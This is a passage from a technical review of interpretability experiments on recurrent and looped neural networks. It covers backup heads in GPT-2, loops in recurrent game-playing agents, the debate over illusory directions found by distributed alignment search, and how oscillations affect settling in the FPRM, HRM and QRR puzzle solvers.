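Silencing can also do too little damage, if other parts of the network compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examined a well-known case in the small language model GPT-2. The model has to supply the name Mary in a sentence where John hands a drink to someone, and three attention heads help it do so. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

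To address this, they measure the effect of removing each remaining component twice, first in the intact model and then with the three main heads removed, and look for components whose effect grows. This identified the known backups with a score of 0.94 on the same scale. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The backups therefore compensate for the loss of particular heads, not for any disturbance of that size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about compensation in a vision model.

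Ahmad and colleagues dispute the view, common among researchers, that such backups are dormant parts that switch on when something fails. In their true-or-false task, many components already opposed the main one before any ablation, so weakening the main component also weakened the opposition. One neuron in the Gemma model contributed −2.1 to the correct answer in the intact model and +3.9 when the main signal was strongly reversed. Within the natural range, the contributions of 68 of the 81 components they tested changed roughly linearly with the dose, with no threshold at which a backup switched on. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 example behaved the same way.

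Under either explanation, a small effect from silencing one component is weak evidence that the component is unimportant. In the timing network with 50 internal units, for example, removing any single unit did no significant damage, but removing many of the slow ones did. If silencing one oscillating unit leaves performance intact, the rest of the network may still be oscillating. The experimenter has to check that the rhythm has stopped everywhere that matters, and silence the remaining oscillating units if it hasn't.

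### Neurons with several jobs

Silencing a neuron may also remove a function unrelated to its oscillation. In Yamaguti and Nakamura's rhythm-switching networks, zeroing the slow units disrupted the fast rhythms far more than holding those units constant did. Even with the slowest 40% of units held constant, the median network kept half of its gamma power.

The difference comes from the units' response curve, which flattens as activity moves away from zero. A unit with activity $r$ passes on small changes with a gain of $1 - r^2$, so a unit resting at 0.5 transmits them at 75% of full strength. In one network, the average gain was 0.79 during beta and 0.86 during gamma. When Yamaguti and Nakamura kept the weights fixed and gradually changed only the gains from their beta to their gamma values, the frequency of the dominant growing mode moved from the beta band into the gamma band. The steady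 activity of the slow units helps set these gains, and zeroing those units removes that activity.

Freezing also has a limit. Yamaguti and Nakamura froze the slow units at a different average for each rhythm, so they supplied the correct steady activity themselves. The result shows that the slow units do not have to oscillate once that activity is in place, but their activity may still have to change to get there.

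A neuron may also both influence other neurons and feed the readout directly. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) separates these roles by zeroing a neuron's signals to the rest of the network while leaving its connection to the output intact. Any change in the output then comes from altered dynamics, not from a missing term in the readout. The same technique could confirm that Torre's kick neurons act by moving the network's state.

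Sometimes silencing neurons cannot separate two functions, whichever neurons are chosen. Krause and colleagues trained networks to add up whichever of two inputs a cue indicated, and calculated operative dimensions separately for each cue. A network rebuilt from the dimensions for one cue performed poorly on the other, so the two functions relied on largely different parts of the weight matrix. The researchers did not see this division in individual units, and silencing units one by one could easily have failed to reveal it.

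## Scrambling or transplanting parts of the internal state

Researchers can replace the values in part of a network instead of silencing it. Scrambling fills the part with random numbers, which destroys the information it held, while transplanting fills it with values from another run. Because a transplant brings in information from the other run, it can show what the part contributes as well as whether the network needs it. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* combines both methods in a test on game-playing agents whose internal state settles into loops.

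### Agents that repeat the same level

Some of the agents navigated random mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, seeing only the 3 × 3 area around them. Others played Procgen games such as CoinRun, Heist and Jumper from images of the screen. The researchers trained plain recurrent networks, gated recurrent units (GRUs, which learn how much of the old state to overwrite) and Mamba models. For training they used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well, and PPO, which uses gradients.

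Each agent played the same maze or level several times in a row. After each episode it returned to the start but kept its internal state, so it could use what it had found in earlier episodes. In the mazes, training rewarded a short path in the last episode.

Once an agent found a good route, it kept repeating it, and its internal state traced a closed loop whose period matched the episode length. These loops appeared with all three architectures and both training methods. The full state returned to within about 0.00001 of its starting point after one period, so the loops were not an artifact of PCA.

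### What recovery from a push shows

To find out whether the loops were stable, the researchers ran each agent twice, the second time with a tiny change to its state, and measured the distance $\delta_k$ between the two runs after $k$ steps. Their finite-time Lyapunov indicator is the average rate at which this distance grows:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\log\frac{\delta_{k+1}}{\delta_k}.$$

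The intermediate distances cancel, so the indicator depends only on the first and last. A distance that shrinks by 1% per step gives an indicator of about −0.01. Over 1,000 steps, the indicators clustered below zero for trained agents, meaning that nearby states converged, and above zero for random networks, meaning that they diverged.

A stable fixed point also gives a negative indicator, so a negative value doesn't show that there is a loop. It also counts against a self-sustained limit cycle, because the phase of such a cycle can shift freely, which would bring the indicator close to zero over a long run. Values clearly below zero suggest that something, most likely the agent's observations, holds the phase in place.

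The researchers also added random noise to the state at a single moment. In most games the state soon returned to the same loop. In Bossfight and Bigfish, where other characters keep moving, it wandered for much longer.

Recovery shows that a loop is stable, but not that the agent uses it. In the earlier example with three readouts, the circle could attract nearby states and still have no effect on the store. Conversely, a network may depend on a memory held on a line of resting states, even though that memory does not recover from a push along the line.

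The direction of a perturbation can also matter more than its size. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a cycling task in which a brief pulse indicated whether the two outputs should rotate clockwise or anticlockwise. Some networks, called "aligned", had small readout weights, so their output had to come from the largest components of their activity. "Oblique" networks had large readout weights, and their output came from small components nearly at right angles to the largest ones.

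Schuessler and colleagues then pushed the network's state once, by the same distance, along either the first principal component or the readout weights. The push along the principal component permanently shifted the phase of the output in both kinds of network. The push along the readout weights had a visible lasting effect only in the aligned network. In the oblique network it caused a bigger immediate jump in the output, but the original rhythm then resumed. On the four other tasks they tried, oblique networks were also less affected in the long term by pushes along the readout weights.

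The oblique network recovers best from perturbations along the direction that determines its output, because training has produced negative feedback that suppresses noise there. A network can therefore recover quickly from a perturbation along a direction it uses heavily.

The network's largest rotation is misleading for a different reason. It looks unrelated to the output because it turned the same way on both kinds of trial, while the outputs turned in opposite directions, and because the first two principal components accounted for only 0.5% of the output's variance. But pushing the state along the first component permanently shifted the output's timing, so a rotation that contributes little to the output directly can still matter through its effect on the rest of the network.

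### Why repeated episodes produce loops

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* attributes the agents' loops to repeated observations. An agent that takes the same route in every episode receives the same sequence of observations each time, which drives its network periodically.

The explanation uses a theorem. Suppose that within some region of states, every step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most $q$, where $q$ is less than 1, and never takes the state out of the region. If the input repeats every $T$ steps, the region contains exactly one trajectory with that period, and every other trajectory in the region converges to it. Each period multiplies the distance between two trajectories by at most $q^T$. With $q = 0.9$ and $T = 20$, at most about 12% of the original distance remains after one period and 1.5% after two.

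The theorem does not require the network to oscillate on its own. For example, the single unit described at the start, which halves its old value and adds an alternating input, meets the conditions with $q = 0.5$ but has no oscillatory mode.

The researchers cite the negative indicators and the eigenvalues at 50 points along one GRU agent's loop as evidence that trained agents also meet the conditions. The eigenvalue check is weaker than it looks because it treats the network as if it changed continuously, which amounts to subtracting 1 from each eigenvalue of the update and checking that the real part is negative. An eigenvalue of −1.2 would pass, even though it produces an alternation that grows at every step.

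The agent also contributes to the rhythm, because its actions determine what it sees next. To find self-sustaining loops, the researchers recorded the observations and actions from one period of an agent's behaviour. They started the network from each of 100,000 random states and fed it those observations repeatedly for 1,000 steps. They kept a loop only if the state returned to its starting point after one period and the network produced the recorded action at every step.

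Most of the loops failed the second condition. The researchers call these "ghost orbits". A real agent on a ghost orbit would choose different actions, see different things and leave the loop.

This filter shows that a periodic input isn't enough to produce a working agent. Cycling alone doesn't explain why an agent succeeds, because ghost orbits cycle with the same period and in response to the same observations. The useful loops differ from ghost orbits in where they lie in the state space and which actions the readout produces there.

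### Transplanting the memory of a maze

The researchers next examined whether loops that lie close together go with similar behaviour. They turned each route into a picture that is brightest along the path and fades with distance. They represented each loop by its centre, the average of all its states. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then finds a direction $u$ for the centres $x$ and a direction $v$ for the pictures $y$ that make the two as strongly correlated as possible:

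$$\rho = \max_{u,v}\ \mathrm{corr}\left(u^{\top}x,\; v^{\top}y\right).$$

The method then finds further pairs in the same way. In trained agents, the correlation stayed above 0.7 for the first ten pairs. In a control made of random states that merely produced the right actions, it dropped sharply after the third pair.

The researchers intervened on the memory of GRU agents trained on mazes with evolution strategies to test whether the agents use these directions, which a correlation alone can't show. Such an agent normally starts with an empty memory and takes about 250 steps to explore the maze and settle on a route. The researchers took a state from a loop on which an agent had already settled, expressed it in CCA coordinates, replaced some of the coordinates with random numbers, and converted the result back into an ordinary state. They gave this state to the agent at the start of an episode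 and recorded how long the agent took to converge.

| Memory at the start | Most common convergence time |
|---|---|
| Empty | about 250 steps |
| Complete state from a settled loop | about 50 steps |
| Top CCA directions kept, the rest random | about 50 steps |
| Top CCA directions random, the rest kept | about 250 steps |

The top CCA directions therefore carry nearly everything the agent needs to skip exploring. Randomising the other directions did no visible harm, so noise alone doesn't explain the result. Agents with randomised top directions took about as long as agents with an empty memory, which suggests that they had lost information but were otherwise intact. The description of the experiment gives neither the number of directions kept nor the size of the noise, so it is hard to judge how closely the two disturbances matched.

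The paper concludes that the loops' geometry is "the functional basis of the agent's adaptive behavior". The experiment supports this for the loops' position but does not test whether the cycling matters. The researchers fitted the CCA directions to the centres of the loops, and averaging over a loop removes the phase, so the top coordinates mainly specify which loop the agent is on. They also transplanted only a single state and then let the network run freely in every condition, so nothing stopped the rotation. The agent may not need to cycle, like the averager in the earlier example, which needs only the centre of its circle.

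Some mazes probably require the memory to change along the route. Suppose the route passes two places that look the same in the 3 × 3 view, but the agent has to turn left at one and right at the other. With the same memory at both, it would have the same probability of turning left each time. Its memory therefore has to differ between the two places and keep alternating as the agent repeats the route, much as the state does in a parity network. If each view along the route always requires the same move, a constant memory could be enough.

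One test would be to reset the memory to the loop's centre before every step while the agent could still see the maze. Agents should then fail on routes where identical views require different moves. If they succeeded on the other routes, the loop would be incidental there. Failure on those routes would be less informative, since the centre may be an unfamiliar state. Another test would be to start episodes from different points on the same loop. These states share a centre but differ in phase, so a difference in convergence time would show that phase matters. The paper reports neither test.

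### Random directions as a control

If editing one direction in a network's internal state changes its behaviour, editing other directions might do the same. *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) tests for this in a small world model, a network that learns to predict what an agent will observe next. A probe, which is a simple classifier, detected from the model's 256-number state whether its recent predictions had been poor. Removing the state's component along the associated "confusion direction" lowered the probe's score by 0.586. Removing a random direction of matched scale instead changed the score by an average of 0.001 across 50 directions, with a standard deviation of 0.026.

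Aadithiyan also replaced only that component with its value from another real state that was similar in other respects but had the opposite level of confusion. The probe's score fell by 0.761.

The effect is clearly specific to the direction, but it was measured by the probe's score. Removing the information that a probe reads will lower its score whether or not the model uses that information. The edit also changed decisions about when to check a real observation, but these decisions were based on the probe's score as well. The edit had no more effect than random edits on two measures that did not involve the probe: the drift of the model's imagined futures from reality and its reconstruction of the next observation. Even with a good control, a test of whether an oscillation is necessary should measure how well the network does its task.

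For a fair comparison, the random edits also have to move the state as far as deleting the plane of the oscillation does. That deletion removes the oscillation's whole deviation. In a state of 256 numbers, a random direction captures on average 1/256 of the squared length of any given deviation, so removing it typically changes the state by only about 6% of that length.

### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

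Even an edit that passes these controls can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an edit can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example has an input $x$, three hidden units and an output $y$:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output always equals the input. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the signal.

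Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and transplants information from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit used the difference between the two runs in the first unit to activate the second, and it left the third unit unchanged, even though the experimenter seems to have found where the network holds its input.

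Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, on the name-completion task described earlier. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that transplanting along it changes the answer. In one layer, transplanting along the learned direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but transplanting the layer's entire hidden activity increased the preference by 8%. When they deleted the part of the direction that has no connection to later computation, the effect of transplanting along it fell to 13.5%.

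Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same deletion to the third unit of the toy network, which carries the signal. This left the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a transplant along it gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect. By this test, the correct direction would be an illusion too. They also noted that the GPT-2 edit changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpreted as a failure to find any relevant structure.

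The first objection is a good one, because a large drop after the deletion does not prove that an edit is misleading. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy network, where rotating the axes swaps the two directions' roles. Their reply to the second objection is reasonable. Several components often contribute to the same result, so one that consistently halves the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Their best evidence in GPT-2 is that the whole layer did not have the effect attributed to one of its directions.

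Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose this comparison with the whole state as a general reference. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of transplants along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of transplanting everything. In the toy network the sum is exact. Transplanting the whole state raises the output by 4, with +4 from the misleading direction, +4 from the third unit, and −4 from the remaining direction, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$. In normal operation, the contributions of the misleading and remaining directions cancel.

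A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state counteracts it. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a DAS direction changed a language model's answer three times as much as the whole state did. Most of this excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding ever larger effects. Comparing a direction with the whole state can still miss a misleading one, since the misleading direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

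A direction trained for its effect is also more likely to work through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen planted such pathways in language models, and 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task depended on them, at least when the pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from at least 94% to just under 90%.

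The maze transplant is less exposed to this problem. CCA selected its directions by comparing loops with routes, without using the effect of any edit, and transplanting them worked about as well as transplanting the whole state, not better. An experimenter can take the same precaution with an oscillation by identifying the rotating plane from the network's dynamics, for instance from a single mode of its Jacobian, before measuring the effect of an edit.

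Both coordinates of that plane should come from the same donor state. Otherwise, as Grant and colleagues showed, the edit can combine natural values into an unnatural state. On a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from the point at 90 degrees and the second from the point at 0 degrees gives the centre, (0, 0), where phase is undefined. Copying both coordinates from another point on the circle changes the phase and keeps the state on the circle.

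## Damping the oscillation and leaving the rest of the state alone

An oscillation is easier to isolate near a state where the network comes to rest. Park and Rusch used the Jacobian at that state to identify the oscillating part and its effect on everything else. They then shrank the oscillation in two looped puzzle solvers, FPRM and HRM, while keeping the rest of the state fixed. The oscillation delayed settling near a solution, but suppressing a similar motion earlier seems to have made FPRM lose some correct answers.

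### The two puzzle solvers

FPRM has about 7 million parameters in two transformer layers, which it applies repeatedly. At the start of every round it mixes the puzzle back into its state. If the layers turn the state $z$ into $f(z)$, the model moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way there:

$$z' = (1-\eta)\,z + \eta f(z).$$

The procedure starts with $\eta = 1$ (no damping). Whenever ten rounds pass without a new smallest gap between $z$ and $f(z)$, it multiplies $\eta$ by 0.997. It stops when the largest difference between $z$ and $f(z)$ in any coordinate is less than 10% of the largest coordinate.

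HRM has 27 million parameters in two modules, one fast and one slow. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which the fast module updates its state several times and then the slow module updates once. The answer comes from the slow module. This cycle is itself a rhythm, but it does not appear in Park and Rusch's analysis, which compares states only after whole cycles. HRM may not need the hierarchy, since *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports similar performance from a version with only the fast module, enlarged to eight layers.

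Most of the experiments use Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard puzzles with one solution each. A model gets credit only if it fills in every cell correctly. Movahedi and colleagues report 94.2% accuracy for FPRM and 55.0% for HRM.

### Splitting the state near a solution

Let $z^*$ be a fixed point that gives the correct answer, and let $\delta = z - z^*$ be a small deviation from it. The deviation at the next step is then $\delta' = J\delta$.

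To isolate an alternation, Park and Rusch look for a weighted sum of the coordinates, $u = w^{\top}\delta$, whose next value depends only on its current value. This works if $w$ is a left eigenvector of the Jacobian, so that $w^{\top}J = -r\,w^{\top}$. Then

$$u' = w^{\top}J\delta = -r\,u.$$

A spiral needs two such sums. In general, $U$ is a matrix whose perpendicular unit columns satisfy $U^{\top}J = SU^{\top}$, and $S$ is a small matrix that turns and shrinks $u = U^{\top}\delta$. The rest of the state is $e = \delta - Uu$. Substituting $\delta = e + Uu$ into $\delta' = J\delta$ gives

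$$u' = Su, \qquad e' = Ae + Bu.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the remainder would evolve by itself, and $B$ describes how strongly the oscillation affects it. The remainder does not affect the oscillation, because $e$ does not appear in the equation for $u$.

A two-number example shows what follows from this. Let $u' = -0.95u$ and $e' = 0.5e + u$, with both starting at 1. Then $e$ takes the values 1, 1.5, −0.2, 0.80, −0.46 and so on, according to

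$$e_t = 1.69\,(0.5)^t - 0.69\,(-0.95)^t.$$

The first term is the remainder's own response, which shrinks a thousandfold in 10 steps. The second comes from the oscillation and takes about 135 steps to shrink as much. After 10 steps, $e$ is still −0.41, almost all of it from the second term, and it keeps changing sign. The oscillation slows the decay of the remainder, which would settle quickly by itself.

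Park and Rusch prove the general version. If the oscillation has modulus $r$ below 1, and everything in the remainder decays faster, the time for $e$ to come within a small distance $\epsilon$ of rest is approximately

$$\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{-\log r},$$

give or take a constant number of steps. The size of the oscillation affects only that constant. In the example, halving $u$ at the start saves about 14 steps, while setting it to zero removes the slow term entirely. If $r$ is exactly 1, the remainder never settles. With $u' = -u$ in the example, $e$ ends up jumping between +0.67 and −0.67 forever.

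The theorem describes what happens eventually, so it does not guarantee a noticeable delay. If the coupling in the example were 0.0001 instead of 1, the slow term would start at about 0.00007, and a researcher who counted anything below 0.001 as settled would see no delay. Researchers therefore have to measure how strong the effect is in a trained network.

### Removing the oscillation once

Park and Rusch used a numerical solver to find fixed points that give the correct answer, then calculated the Jacobian at each. They kept the cases in which the slowest mode was oscillatory and had a modulus no greater than 1. Its modulus exceeded that of the next slowest mode by a median of only 0.018 in FPRM and 0.035 in HRM. A small gap still matters when the moduli are near 1, because a mode with modulus 0.99 takes about 690 steps to shrink a thousandfold, while one with modulus 0.972 takes about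 240.

They then ran each model normally until it was close enough to the solution for the linear equations to apply. At that point they multiplied $u$ by 1, ½ or 0, left $e$ unchanged, and let the model continue without further edits. A single edit is enough because nothing in $e$ feeds back into $u$, so once $u$ is zero it stays close to zero.

The equations predict how much the remainder differs between the runs at each later step. The prediction uses only the Jacobian and the state at the time of the edit, with nothing fitted to later steps. It closely matched the measured differences in both models, including the alternation in FPRM and the slow spiral in HRM. Halving $u$ halved the response. The predicted reductions in settling time also matched the observed ones.

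This is strong evidence that the oscillation causes part of the delay. Park and Rusch measured the delay in layer passes (evaluations of a single layer) because one step of HRM involves 24 and one step of FPRM only two. With the leading mode factored out, the median settling time fell from 218 to 162 layer passes in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. The oscillation accounts for about a quarter of the settling time in FPRM and an eighth in HRM, much less than in the example with two numbers. In HRM it is barely a rhythm, because a typical run settles before the slow spiral completes one turn.

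Removing the oscillation did not change FPRM's answers, but this is a weak test of whether the model needs it. The edits began close to a state that already gives the correct answer, and the readout can tolerate small changes in the state because it picks one digit for each cell. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that the information HRM needs is spread across its activity, so a single plane is unlikely to hold much of the solution. This may be another reason HRM tolerates small changes. The experiment supports calling the oscillation incidental during the final approach, but it does not test how the model found the solution.

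### Suppressing the alternation from early on

To test the earlier part of the computation, Park and Rusch suppressed FPRM's alternation continuously. The Jacobian at the solution is little help here, since the state may still be far away. Instead, they estimated a single alternating direction $U$ from the model's preceding updates. If $d$ is the change FPRM would normally make to its state, they replaced it from then on with

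$$d - \tfrac12\,U(U^{\top}d),$$

which halves the movement along $U$ and leaves all other movement unchanged.

Some runs began before the answer had stabilised, while the filled-in grid would still change later in the normal run, and others began after. As a matched control, Park and Rusch also suppressed movement in a non-oscillating direction, removing the same amount of energy (squared length of movement). They compared every run with the normal run on the same puzzle.

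| Intervention | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation suppressed early | −5.9 points | −13.1 to −0.6 |
| Energy-matched control, early | −1.1 points | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Alternation suppressed late | 0.0 points | 0.0 to 0.0 |

Early suppression also made the answer stabilise later. The late result is clear, since an interval of zero width means that practically no puzzle changed from right to wrong or back. The early result is much less certain, because its interval only just excludes zero and overlaps with the control's. Both runs used the same puzzles, so an interval for the difference between them would have been a better test, but Park and Rusch don't report one.

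Halving the movement along $U$ can also remove almost all of the alternation in one step. Suppose the state alternates around some centre and its deviation is multiplied by −0.95 at each step. A deviation of 1 normally becomes −0.95, a movement of −1.95. Half of that movement leaves a deviation of only 0.025. But if the centre is drifting slowly along $U$, the intervention also halves the speed of the drift. The model might be losing accuracy because it makes slower progress along that direction, not because it has stopped alternating. The control makes this less likely, since slowing movement along another direction did little harm, but that direction may have been less important.

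A more selective intervention would replace the state's position along $U$ with the average of its last two positions. This would cancel a steady alternation but leave a slow drift almost unchanged. If early accuracy still fell by about six points, there would be a much stronger case that FPRM uses the alternation itself.

It is also unclear whether the direction that matters early is the same one that delays settling later. Park and Rusch identified the late mode from the Jacobian and the early direction from recent movements, and they claim only that the two motions have the same alternating form. The experiment covers only one model, and Kim found that networks differing only in their starting weights can develop different internal motion.

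If the early effect is real, the alternation may influence which fixed point the state reaches. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) finds that HRM has several fixed points for a puzzle, some of which give wrong answers, and that it usually stays at the first one it encounters. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) also treats failures as convergence to "spurious" attractors. Large early swings might carry FPRM past a wrong fixed point, whereas swings near the correct solution would only delay convergence. This would explain why the timing matters, but nobody has yet tracked which fixed points the state reaches when the oscillation is suppressed.

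### The damping that FPRM already has

FPRM's own damping shortens every movement by the same proportion. If the undamped update has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, the damped one has

$$\mu = 1 - \eta + \eta\lambda.$$

A slight reduction in step size can remove an alternation without much effect on slow, steady progress. With $\eta = 0.965$, an alternation with $\lambda = -0.95$ has a damped eigenvalue of −0.88 and takes 55 steps instead of 135 to shrink a thousandfold. A steady approach with $\lambda = 0.95$ takes 140 steps instead of 135. At $\eta = 0.5$, the steady approach takes twice as long as it would without damping.

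Movahedi and colleagues prove that some step size stabilises a fixed point whenever all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian have real parts below 1. For each eigenvalue, the step has to satisfy

$$\eta < \frac{2(1-\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda)}{|1-\lambda|^2}.$$

Damping also leaves the fixed points in place, since $z' = z$ only if $f(z) = z$. It can still change the trajectory, so a damped run may end at a different fixed point from an undamped one.

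Networks trained with damping solved 90.3% of puzzles when tested with it and 87.2% when tested without it. The lower figure had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so it is uncertain whether damping helps at test time. But the comparison gives no evidence that letting the oscillation run freely helps these networks, which seems to conflict with the loss from early suppression.

Differences in damping strength may explain the conflicting results. In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) tested the public FPRM model on 1,000 puzzles and found that it halted after a median of 126 steps, when the median $\eta$ had fallen only to 0.965. The alternation therefore continued for many steps before the damping had much effect, whereas Park and Rusch halved the movement immediately. Movahedi and colleagues also found that reducing the step size more quickly lowered accuracy.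 This fits the idea that early alternation helps the model, but faster damping also slows all other movement and makes the model stop sooner, so the drop in accuracy may not come from losing the alternation.

Daulbaev and colleagues also found that FPRM usually stops before its state has come to rest. The model solved 89% of the 1,000 puzzles, but every state at which it halted differed from its own update by more than 0.1%, with a median difference of 3.1%. On one puzzle they examined closely, the leading eigenvalues near the halt were −0.13 ± 1.03i, with a modulus of 1.04. The state was therefore spiralling outward, turning by about 97 degrees per step, rather than flipping back and forth. A step size below 0.966 would have reversed the growth. The model still solved the puzzle, although it stopped at a step size of about 0.99, where the spiral was growing by 3% per step.

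The model can answer correctly while its state is still moving, so the readout evidently does not depend on the motion ending. This is consistent with the finding that suppressing the oscillation late does no harm. Park and Rusch's analysis leaves out leading modes with a modulus above 1, so it does not cover the growing spiral. Such growth may be common. Daulbaev and colleagues ran the model for 8,000 steps on 128 puzzles and found signs that some small changes would still grow in 75% of the final states, although their test can also respond to temporary growth.

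### Making a rotation irrelevant by design

Damping may remove something useful, so Park and Rusch tried QRR instead. In this network, described earlier, a rotation shared by all of a cell's numbers cannot affect the answer or when the network stops.

Suppose a cell of the puzzle has a single complex number as its state. At each step, the number's angle increases by 30 degrees and its length $\rho$ changes according to $\rho' = 2 + 0.5(\rho - 2)$. If the readout uses only the length, its input quickly settles at 2, although the number keeps circling forever. In the earlier notation, the angle is $u$, the length is $e$, and the coupling $B$ is zero. Because the angle doesn't affect the length, the rotation can't slow the length's convergence.

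In QRR, both the lengths and the relative angles of a cell's numbers carry information. Only a rotation shared by all of a cell's numbers should be irrelevant, and every part of the network has to preserve this symmetry. When information passes from one cell to another, the network first multiplies it by a phase that cancels the difference between the cells' rotations. The network also gives the puzzle input the cell's current phase when the input enters the state. The feed-forward layers scale each signal by an amount that depends only on its length. As a result, rotating a cell before an update has the same effect as rotating it afterwards.

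The stopping rule compares the state $z$ with its update $T(z)$ after undoing the best-matching rotation $g$ of each cell:

$$r_G = \min_g \frac{\lVert T(z) - g\cdot z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}.$$

This is close to zero when the cells are merely rotating, and larger when anything else is still changing.

QRR solved 97.9% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, compared with 91.5% for the public FPRM model. It halted after a median of 27 steps instead of 122, and 0.1% of its halted answers were wrong, compared with 8.9% for FPRM. Each QRR layer pass took about 1.5 times as long, but the median puzzle took 1.9 seconds instead of 5.4. The results on mazes were closer. On one set, QRR scored 85.8% and FPRM 86.4%. On another, where each maze has a unique route, QRR scored 97.0%, compared with 94.7% for an FPRM that Park and Rusch trained themselves, but QRR took slightly longer to halt.

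These results do not show that FPRM's alternation is unnecessary, because Park and Rusch added the irrelevant rotation themselves and do not assume that it corresponds to the slow modes in FPRM or HRM. QRR still has other oscillations, but no single slow mode dominates as much. With the leading mode factored out, the median settling time fell only from 138 to 130 layer passes.

Park and Rusch also trained versions with parts of the design changed:

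| Version | Accuracy | Puzzles on which it halted | Median steps to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete QRR | 97.9% | 98.0% | 27 |
| One rotation shared by all cells | 91.3% | 0% | never halted |
| No momentum | 87.8% | 79.6% | 28 |
| FPRM's layers with momentum | 77.0% | 100% | 12,650 |

The version with one shared rotation solved most puzzles but never met its stopping condition. Park and Rusch attribute this to cells that keep rotating at different rates after the answer has settled. A single shared rotation cannot cancel that movement, so the stopping rule counts it as unfinished computation. This is the study's clearest case of a lasting rotation making a model appear unfinished when its answer is already final.

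The momentum result complicates any simple preference for calm dynamics. Momentum means that QRR adds part of its previous movement to the next one:

$$p' = \beta p + (1-\beta)\,(\text{proposed state} - y), \qquad y' = y + p'.$$

If $\beta = 0.5$, the proposal stays at 0 and $y$ starts at rest at 1, then $y$ goes through 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.125 before returning to 0, whereas moving straight to the proposal would take one step. Momentum can therefore cause overshoot and oscillation, yet removing it lowered QRR's accuracy by about ten points. Losing the overshoot may not be the reason for the drop, because momentum also gives the network information about its recent changes and alters how it learns.

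The accuracy figures also warrant some caution. When Park and Rusch trained FPRM themselves, it reached 83.7% on Sudoku-Extreme, almost eight points below the public model. Movahedi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three training runs. For QRR, Park and Rusch report the best checkpoint from training. QRR's lead over FPRM is large enough to be a convincing result about the two designs, but differences of a few points between ablations are less reliable.

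### Other ways to make looped models settle

Other designs from 2026 are also meant to produce a stable resting state, usually by changing the whole state space or all the slow modes at once. They provide less specific evidence about oscillation than an intervention on one mode does, but they help show what the tasks require.

*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues, 2026) keeps each part of FPRM's state at length 1, so that it moves on the surface of a sphere. Each damped update turns it through only a fraction $\eta$ of the angle towards the proposed state. The spherical model solved 96.6% of Sudoku-Extreme and halted up to 2.7 times sooner than FPRM on the sudoku and maze tasks. The fixed length prevents the state from growing without limit, but the state can still circle on the sphere indefinitely. The model therefore needs damping or strong enough input from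 the puzzle to guarantee that it settles.

Daulbaev and colleagues built a model called GFPR whose state is mainly a set of probabilities for the digits in each cell. At each step, the state moves 70% of the way to the model's proposal. GFPR solved 95.1% of Sudoku-Extreme. On the puzzle where FPRM kept spiralling, it settled to within numerical precision after 27 steps, and the largest eigenvalue they found at its final state was about 0.001. A network can evidently solve such a puzzle without a lasting oscillation. However, GFPR may still have oscillated before settling, and it settled on a wrong grid for a few puzzles.

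Designers sometimes try to ensure stability by limiting how much of the old state a model carries forward directly. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that this does not limit the eigenvalues of the complete update, which also depend on the transformer layers. Suppose the state is a single number, the direct carry is 0.9, and the layers contribute −1.88. The carry is below 1, but the total is −0.98, so the state alternates in sign and takes about 340 steps to shrink a thousandfold.

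In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when looped language models run for more rounds than usual. They began with small transformers trained to add four-digit numbers in four rounds. Depending on where the network normalised its activity, extra rounds either made the state grow until accuracy collapsed or kept it bounded but led to poor answers. So the network has to settle into a state that gives good answers, which settling alone does not ensure.

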